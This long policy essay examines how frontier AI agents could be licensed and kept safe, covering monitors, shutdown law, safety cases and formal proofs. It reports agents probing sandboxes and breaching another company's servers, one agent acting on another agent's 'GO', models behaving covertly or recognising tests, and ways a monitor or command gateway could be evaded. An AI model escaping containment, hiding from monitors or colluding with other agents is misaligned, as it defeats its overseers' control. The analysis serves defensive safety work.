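A general-purpose agent lacks most of what makes the method work. Nothing measures how close an agent is to causing harm in the way that distance from a fence does for a drone. The monitor would have to judge whether each command is dangerous, and catching a clever attack split into harmless-looking steps might require as much understanding as the agent has. The monitor would then be another complex component that nobody could verify. It would also not always have time to react, since a single message can disclose a secret. And the agents in July searched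 persistently for ways around their barriers, which a drone's network does not do.

The fallback is a problem too, because stopping is not always safe. If the coding agent is moving a hospital's records from one database to another and the monitor halts it midway, some records may be in neither place. Halting an agent that is defending a network may let an intruder in. The safe action depends on the task, and choosing it may require the intelligence that the designers were trying not to rely on.

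Developers can get some of the benefit back by rearranging the work. The coding agent could work on a copy of the hospital's database, and a separate program could replace the original only after checking that every record was present. Stopping the agent would then mean discarding the copy. A payment agent could hold each transfer in a queue for an hour before it became final. Simple monitors can also enforce limits they can measure, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted websites. For each type of task, the applicant should have to state what condition the agent would leave behind if it stopped at the worst moment. If the applicant could not give an acceptable answer, the licence could exclude that task.

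The agent's own willingness to stop is also worth testing. In OpenAI's evaluation, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier things the longer they worked. It is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. An examiner could give an agent a set of impossible tasks and count how often it reported the problem or stopped safely. Good results would be reassuring, but they would describe the model and could not replace a barrier. During the incident, one agent had doubts about an unauthorised action but went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO".

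### Matching the evidence to the danger

Demanding all this evidence for every component would be wasteful. Aviation uses design assurance levels to decide how much to demand. *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) traces them to guidelines for aircraft software that American and European industry bodies issued in 1992. A component's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Levels A to D match the FAA's four classes of failure, from catastrophic down to minor, and level E covers failures that do not affect safety. The level specifies how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the software, but it does not measure how reliable the result is.

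Cox adapts the scheme to the security of AI systems. She replaces the aircraft, its crew and its passengers with the larger systems that an AI system belongs to, the organisation that runs it, and the people it affects. Her level D, the lowest she would regulate, covers inconvenience to users and losses to the organisation, including stolen models or data. Level C covers economic, social or emotional harm to people and the failure of the organisation.

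Level D seems reasonable for the theft of a shop's recommendation software, but it is much too low for the theft of a frontier model, because the thief would have the model without its safeguards. The scheme would also stop being useful if an authority applied it only to whole systems. The worst thing a frontier agent could do is nearly always catastrophic, so every such agent would be at level A.

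It works better for individual parts. A fault in the code that formats the agent's answers might deserve level D, while a fault in the sandbox might deserve level A. The July incident shows how easy it is to misjudge a part's level. A server that supplied software packages was part of the boundary between the agents and the internet, so it needed as much scrutiny as the sandbox, even though it looked like a convenience. To assign a level correctly, a developer has to ask what else would fail if the agent took control of the part. The developer could argue for a lower level because another barrier would catch the failure, but only after proving that the two barriers are independent.

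### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would put some of these requirements into law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

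The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system only if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules for these companies and would update the rules annually. The text that Lieu posted covers few of the properties above.

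| Property | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Containment | No requirement |
| Least privilege | No requirement |
| Independent monitoring | No requirement, but hiding from a monitor is a trigger for emergency orders |
| Safe fallback and rollback | DHS must consider requiring a switch to a backup system or an earlier version |
| Shutdown | Companies must be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down |
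| Protection of the weights | Companies must preserve the weights after an emergency order, but need not protect them from theft |
| Records | Companies must report incidents within 15 days and preserve operating data after an order |

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the ability to slow a system down as a requirement, but under the posted text, DHS would only have to consider requiring it. The difference matters for a hospital or a power company that depends on a model, because if the supplier has built nothing between normal service and a complete stop, a proportionate order may be impossible to carry out.

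DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

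The thresholds for harm are much lower than the 50 casualties and $1 billion in the bills on catastrophic risk, and the other triggers require no harm. That is sensible, because a system that resists shutdown deserves attention before it causes harm. But the definitions set no minimum severity. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor would cause a covered incident, and a shopping assistant that pursued the wrong bargain might too. Companies might have to send DHS many trivial reports.

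An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, tell users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied, which DHS would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if DHS did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. A federal appeals court could review the order afterwards. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the system by defying an order for 25 days.

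All four triggers exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so DHS might not have been able to issue an order about it. Anadolu Agency treats the breach as a warning that would not necessarily have activated the law. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and government lawyers could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the question by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

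### Would the switch help?

Lieu and Moran start from the fact that no law requires developers to keep a working means of intervention. In their announcement, they also object that the government had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's models in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, added that cars can go fast because they have brakes.

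The sponsors' claim that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the suspension of Fable is doubtful. Besides the difficulty with testing, none of the triggers clearly covers what Amazon's researchers did with Fable, which was to bypass the model's safeguards without causing any damage. A government that wanted Fable offline for that reason would probably have had to use export controls again, and the bill would not stop it from doing so.

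The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI's role became public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). These dates are evidence against the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects more strongly in the same article. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The July timeline supports him. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July. DHS could not have ordered a halt to something the developer had not recognised, and the bill would have given OpenAI another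 15 days to report it. However, his objection applies only to the government's order, because the requirement that companies be able to stop their own systems does not depend on how fast DHS works.

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. The bill is open to this criticism because a company could comply with an excellent off switch but no monitor to detect when it is needed. But this seems a better argument for also requiring a monitor than for requiring nothing.

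He is less persuasive on competition. He compares the bill with the long approval process that held back commercial drones in America while China's industry grew, and notes that American law does not govern Chinese AI. But the drone rules made companies wait for permission, which this bill would not do, so the comparison would be stronger against a licence. Companies that run models on their own servers can also presumably cut off users already.

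His last worry is abuse, because a government that can switch off an information system can interfere with speech. The bill's protections include a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and court review. The company also operates the switch itself, so officials cannot shut the system down directly. But an emergency order has no expiry date, and a company might spend weeks offline before a judge considered its case. ARI proposes that such orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, which would be a considerable improvement.

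Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what they shut off and when that is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill is reasonably clear about who decides, since it names the Homeland Security secretary and the officials he or she must consult. It is less clear about when an order is justified, given how much the phrase about unintended goals could cover. It also doesn't define "shut down", so an order might mean closing the public service, or it might extend to copies on customers' own servers, versions that staff use internally and smaller models derived from the same weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running both the model behind the breach and its derivatives. Under the bill, a company would have to guess whether DHS expected the same.

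## The written argument that a system is safe

A developer could collect network maps, permission lists and drill results as evidence for its barriers, monitors and shutdown arrangements, but somebody would still have to explain why this evidence shows that the system is safe enough. In several older industries, the company seeking permission has to write that explanation, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting.

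Safety cases developed in response to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, in industries where safety had meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports critics' objection that those rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as Buhl and colleagues' example that an AI system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Testing alone could not show so low a rate in any practical time, so the case relies mostly on argument. The developer breaks the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it and supports each with evidence. One sub-claim might be that the model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon.

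The developer must also state its assumptions and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the model's version and who can use it. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they cannot control. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks, which an AI developer must not ignore.

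Finally, the developer should list any reasons it has to think that a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. Engineers call these reasons "defeaters".

Suppose the coding agent's monitor caught all 300 attacks in a trial. A test report would include that result, and a compliance checklist would mark the monitor as tested. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those 300 attacks resemble what real attackers would try, and why a monitor that might still miss nearly one attack in 100 is good enough given the other barriers.

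The developer would have to defend its own safety plan in the same way. Ball's certifiers would at first mainly check that developers followed their plans, but Buhl and colleagues would also require the developer to show why following the plan keeps the risk acceptable. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces her otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer, as it is under a licence.

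### One claim worked out

Suppose a developer claims that an agent in a particular test environment cannot reach any machine that is not on a fixed list. The argument is that the agent would need a route to reach such a machine, that the developer has found and closed every route, and that the environment in use is the one the developer examined.

| Step | Evidence | The step fails if |
|---|---|---|
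| 1. The developer has listed every route out | Network scans, an inventory of services, and a search by testers for unlisted routes | A service has a connection that nobody recorded |
| 2. No direct route is open | Attempts to contact outside machines from the test machine, using every type of traffic | A setting lets one type of traffic through |
| 3. No service offers an indirect route, even if the agent takes it over | Testers receive full control of each service and try to get out | The agent can find a flaw that the testers missed |
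| 4. Escaping from the sandbox does not open a route | Testers start with control of the underlying computer and try to get out | That computer holds login details for a machine that is online |
| 5. The environment in use matches the one that the testers examined | Software compares the two continuously and stops the run if they differ | The comparison leaves out a setting that matters |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evidence of this kind. The company runs its training in sandboxes on virtual machines, inside a network cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape.

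The claim depends on all five steps, so it fails if any one of them fails. OpenAI's package server would have defeated step 3 in July, and Anthropic's configuration error would have defeated step 2. Small doubts also accumulate. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each step and her doubts are independent, she can be only about 77 per cent sure of the claim (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To be 99 per cent sure of the claim, she would need to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each step.

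The most doubtful assumption is that the testers are at least as good as the agent at finding ways out. Steps 1, 3 and 4 all depend on it, and if it is false, the testers' failure to escape proves very little. The assumption also becomes less plausible as training continues, because training is meant to produce a more capable model. The developer could limit the claim to versions of the model that have attacked the environment and failed to escape, and pause the run whenever a new version finds a route that earlier testers missed.

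### When a regulator should require one

Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways already use safety cases in licensing. Buhl and colleagues compare this approach with specific rules, such as a requirement to run a named test. They find that safety cases are preferable under these conditions:

- experts have little confidence about which exact precautions would be enough;
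- rules are slow to change once a regulator has made them;
- developers know much more than the regulator;
- the activity is very risky;
- the requirement would apply to only a few companies;
- those companies could afford to comply.

In 2024 they thought most of these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI, but they said only that high risk was possible, since experts disagreed about it. The breaches of 2026 make the high-risk condition easier to accept, although none came near the bills' definition of a catastrophe. The paper concludes that regulators of frontier AI should favour safety cases when judging whether a deployment is too risky. *From Principles to Rules* gives similar advice, but Schuett and Anderljung worked on both papers, so the agreement is not independent.

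The approach has drawbacks for the public as well as for developers. Assessing an argument takes much more judgement than checking compliance with a rule, so a regulator may treat similar companies differently. Outsiders may struggle to notice this unequal treatment, since a safety case can be long, technical and partly secret. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest combining safety cases with rules. A regulator could set rules for risks that it understands well, and turn the best practices from safety cases into rules for later models of similar capability. For the test environment above, a rule could require the developer to try to open an outside web page before every run, and the developer's safety case could cover the harder steps.

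They also say that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers what a good safety case looks like. Meanwhile, a regulator without the power to block a model could still require developers to submit cases, and learn from them. But they argue that the lack of reliable safeguards is no reason to wait, because developers shouldn't deploy a dangerous model if nobody can write an adequate case for it.

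### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, two months after it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines on what a developer should document during training. The guidelines propose making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, often by automated graders. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such cases can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

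The technical guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, amount to evidence for four claims.

1. Training does not reward cheating. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks, and graders penalise a model that exploits a flaw in its environment.
2. The developer knows how the model behaves. It tracks how often the model recognises tests, and sets thresholds that would block the run.
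3. The model cannot get out. The developer uses intermediate versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service that the model could touch.
4. Staff would notice misbehaviour and stop it. A live monitor misses as little as possible, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The document also covers how the company should decide whether to go ahead with the run. According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, staff would write dissents explaining how the run might go wrong, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would have to approve it. After an incident, the company would look for the root cause and disclose what it found.

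The guidelines leave out internal use and public release, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Until that framework sets how strict a threshold must be, a developer could claim to have one even if it promised to stop a run only when the model recognised 95 per cent of its tests. More fundamentally, a list of good practices is closer to a checklist than to an argument, and the developer would still have to show that following them made the run safe enough. thezvi thinks that even full compliance would fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi would also classify any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it.

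In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

### Models that recognise a test

Much of the evidence in any AI safety case comes from tests of the model's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published a study of training designed to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule. After the training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less common, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

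Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.05 per cent. The rule of three also stops working. If the model recognised 297 out of 300 clean tests, the developer has only three informative results, and three clean trials rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

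A developer could correct for this if it knew which tests the model had recognised. The obvious way to find out is to read the model's reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, refers to a drop in the monitorability of reasoning in Astra-class models, which include GPT-6 Astra. Korbak had worked at OpenAI on finding the cause. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

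The two problems make each other worse. If a model mentions tests less often than its predecessor, it may be recognising fewer of them, or it may have stopped writing down what it recognises. A blocking threshold based on written reasoning would let through a model that had stopped writing it down. The developer could also no longer treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as good evidence that the model had no harmful plan.

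### What could replace the lost evidence

Buhl and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer might use. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, that controls around the model would prevent such harm, that the model can be trusted not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe.

When the paper appeared in 2024, developers could mostly argue that a model was safe because it lacked the ability to do serious harm. They can no longer argue this for every risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. The argument that a model can be trusted weakens most when models recognise tests and reveal less in their reasoning. If an argument relies on another AI system, the same problem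 arises for that system.

In the worked example, the argument rests on the controls. The developer never claims that the agent wants to stay inside the environment, so the argument holds even if the agent's good behaviour in tests was an act. But a developer that uses models to attack its environment must consider whether they are attacking as well as they can. It could leave a known gap in some trials and count how often the attacking model finds and reports it. Failure to report the gap would show that the model is a weak or unwilling attacker. The model could still report this gap and withhold others it found.

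A developer can also monitor the model's internal activity. Help Net Security describes classifiers at OpenAI that do this each time the model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. It is useful because it does not depend entirely on what the model writes. But the developer would have to show that the classifiers detect forms of misbehaviour that nobody has yet caught, which is difficult because there are no examples to test them on.

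Records of real use also provide evidence, without the artificial setting of a test, but the developer gets them only after accepting some risk. They therefore suit a gradual release, in which a model must behave well with limited access before it receives more.

A regulator could also require developers to show that people can still monitor a model before making it more capable. By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. This condition is sensible because a more persuasive document would not make up for a model that people cannot monitor.

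OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A licensing authority would need a better measure before it could hold two companies to the same limits.

### Arguing towards the answer

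In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for the case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, so they set out to document its safety instead of looking for reasons to doubt it.

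An AI developer with a very expensive model ready for release would face a similar temptation. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. They also note that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

The usual remedy is to have someone other than the author challenge the argument. For each claim, the challenger lists the best reasons it might be false. The author then has to answer with evidence, narrow the claim or leave the objection in the document as unresolved. In the worked example, a challenger would object that the agent may be better than the testers at finding a way out. The author could not fully answer this objection and would have to narrow the claim.

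AI companies have begun to do some of this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has engaged four outside groups, including Apollo. Apollo will test whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic says it has run several limited exercises to attack its own arguments about whether its models behave as intended, and that it would need more before calling those arguments thoroughly tested.

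Staff also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. Korbak and two colleagues wrote their letter after OpenAI dismissed them. One of the three, Wang, had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the written dissents that OpenAI's guidelines provide for will be much less useful.

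Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would stop dangerous deployments. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Buhl and colleagues accept much of the premise but conclude that a developer without an adequate case should not deploy. They and Westover disagree largely about whether an authority would refuse permission. A law could make refusal easier by counting unresolved objections against the applicant and making the authority publish its reasons for overruling any of them.

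Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous deployment with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. A rival could steal a company's methods before the company asked to release a model. OpenAI's guidelines would bring the decision forward to training, although a developer would need to address theft separately. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer limits that apply regardless of the safety case, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research. These limits would be easier to apply because nobody would have to judge an argument, but they would restrict a well-contained model as much as a dangerous one.

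## What mathematical proof could and could not guarantee

In the worked safety case, the claim that an agent could not leave its test environment depended on the testers being at least as good as the agent at finding ways out. For some parts of a safety architecture, a developer could instead rely on a mathematical proof, which covers every input, including those no tester has thought of.

Formal verification starts with a specification, which states mathematically what the system must do, and a model, which describes how the system behaves. Engineers then prove that every behavior the model allows satisfies the specification. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

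### A gateway that forwards only allowed commands

Suppose every command the coding agent sends to other machines has to pass through a gateway. The gateway forwards commands that are on a list of allowed commands, *A*, and discards the rest. The developer wants to prove that the gateway never forwards a command outside *A*.

Let *F* be the set of commands that the gateway has forwarded so far. The specification requires that *F* ⊆ *A* (every command in *F* is also in *A*) at all times, whatever the agent sends. The model consists of the gateway's two rules. The proof has three steps.

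1. At the start, the gateway has forwarded nothing. *F* is empty, so *F* ⊆ *A*.
2. Suppose *F* ⊆ *A* when a new command *c* arrives. If *c* is in *A*, the gateway forwards it, and *F* gains a member of *A*. If *c* is not in *A*, *F* stays the same. In both cases *F* ⊆ *A* still holds.
3. The property holds at the start and no command can break it, so it holds after any number of commands.

The proof rules out a failure in any sequence of commands, however long, whereas 3 million trials without a failure would support only the claim, by the rule of three, that the gateway fails on fewer than one in a million commands.

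Attempting a proof can also expose mistakes. Suppose a developer adds a queue for commands that the gateway could not deliver because the network was down, and lets administrators edit the list. The specification must now require that each command was on the list at the moment the gateway forwarded it. The developer would be unable to prove this, because an administrator might remove a command from the list while a copy was waiting in the queue, a combination that a tester might never try.

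The proof would not guarantee that the gateway is useful or that it stops every attack. A gateway that blocked everything would also satisfy the specification, so the developer needs to prove separately that allowed commands get through. The agent could also carry out an attack by splitting it into allowed commands. Or suppose the gateway checks only the first word of each line, while the receiving machine treats a semicolon as the start of a second command. The agent could then get a forbidden command through by placing it after an allowed one on the same line. The proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a wrong definition of a command.

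### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method from small programs to AI systems and their effects on the world. The gateway's specification covers only what goes in and what comes out. To check a specification about people getting hurt, the developer also needs a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of each output. The scheme combines the safety specification and the world model with a verifier, which produces the guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system will not violate the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will.

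They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret; 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | No world model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
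| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated search for inputs that fool the system; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. China's question banks would be at level 2. The gateway proof would reach at least level 9 for verification, but its specification would be at level 3 because it covers one limited property. A proof of something trivial could easily satisfy a law that required only "level 9 verification", so the law would also have to set the specification.

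The guarantee also depends on the world model being right. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, and the developer has proved that the system is safe for *n* steps under the model. According to the paper, the probability that the system will be safe in reality for all *n* steps is then at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million and the coding agent takes a million steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the developer would need a model that was wrong no more than about once in 100 million steps. If it could establish this only by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, it would need some 300 million correct predictions in a row, so the testing problem would have moved from the AI system to the world model.

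Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They would put precise limits on actions in physical, digital and social systems, and require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Both also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes their plan to extend the proofs down to sensors and processors. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

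If "guarantees" means "proves", their claim is nearly true by definition. That does not mean a licence should demand proof. The NRC certifies reactors on reasonable assurance, and the FAA combines calculation with a disciplined development process. It is more practical to ask how much engineers have proved about real systems.

### The seL4 kernel

The standard example of mathematically verified software is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, and a microkernel is a minimal kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, says it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group proved that 7,500 lines of the C code do what the specification requires. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 27 lines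 for every line of verified code.

The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and research. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and methods.

The original proof did not cover the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Its conclusions hold only if that code is correct and the processor behaves as its manual describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that such assumptions are an advantage, because a reviewer can examine a short list of them instead of thousands of lines of code. That seems right as long as the list is complete and somebody examines it. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. For example, one program might pass secrets to another through tiny variations in timing, which the model may be too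 coarse to describe.

Formal verification has held up well against attack. Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme that built formally verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Tests of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), provide similar evidence. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who spent about six years of computer time looking for cases where compilers produced wrong code. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find none.

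A verified kernel can be one barrier in a safety architecture, since it can stop an agent in one compartment from reading data in another. The proof does not show whether the agent should have been given its permissions.

### Three doubtful premises

A standard that required proof for a whole AI system would work only if people could define harm exactly, model the system's surroundings well enough, and prove something useful about a trained network.

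Dalrymple and colleagues treat the difficulty of defining harm as a serious problem. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a network. Requirements that are easier to define may fail because a system can meet them and still do the damage they were meant to prevent. For example, a coding agent that is forbidden to delete files can still overwrite them with blanks.

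They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. This is only partly convincing, because a human reviewer can reject a bad result without having defined "bad" in advance, while a proof checker cannot. Their better reply is to choose conservative specifications, such as the gateway's list, which may forbid some harmless actions but are easy to state.

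Critics have also challenged the second premise. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing. The objection about physics is the weaker of the two, since present theories are extremely accurate for the conditions in which computers operate, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. Human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in a broad set, rather than predicting what people will do. But if the set includes everything a customer might do with a program that the coding agent wrote, it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

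The paper also argues that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. But an AI carrying out one plan has to predict only what that plan will run into, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try.

As for the third premise, engineers can already prove some things about neural networks that control physical equipment. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann accepts that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. She suggests looking for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom, so we can know where it will end up without tracing its path. Similarly, if engineers can find a quantity that always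 falls until the grid is stable, they have shown that the grid will settle. They can train a second network to propose such a quantity and then check the proposal mathematically.

Mathematical proof works for a power grid because engineers have equations that describe the grid, but they have none for a conversation or for what a coding agent will do next. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model will not try to deceive its users, and it is not clear what formal specification such a proof would use.

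A developer can prove things about a network's output instead of the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that translates programs from one programming language to another. For each translation, the developer proves that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The proof concerns only the program, so the developer does not need to understand how the model works. The method suits code and instructions to machines, but it would not help with an email to a customer, which has no exact meaning to check.

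### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme set up by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into practice, but its plan has changed. Originally, other AI agents would act under a "gatekeeper", which ARIA defined as a system with a formal world model, safety specifications, and machine-learning components that would propose actions and generate proofs that those actions were safe. The programme would demonstrate the gatekeeper on tasks such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

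In November 2025 ARIA stopped the £18 million machine-learning part of the plan. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of applications in energy, medicine and similar fields. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might withhold high-risk AI from open release. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. These are reasons to doubt that anyone would adopt the method in time, but they do not show that it is mathematically unsound. They still matter for a licence, because a standard cannot require a gatekeeper that nobody has built.

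The programme has so far produced mainly theory and groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematicians and computer scientists who are developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs, with some projects finished and others still running. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

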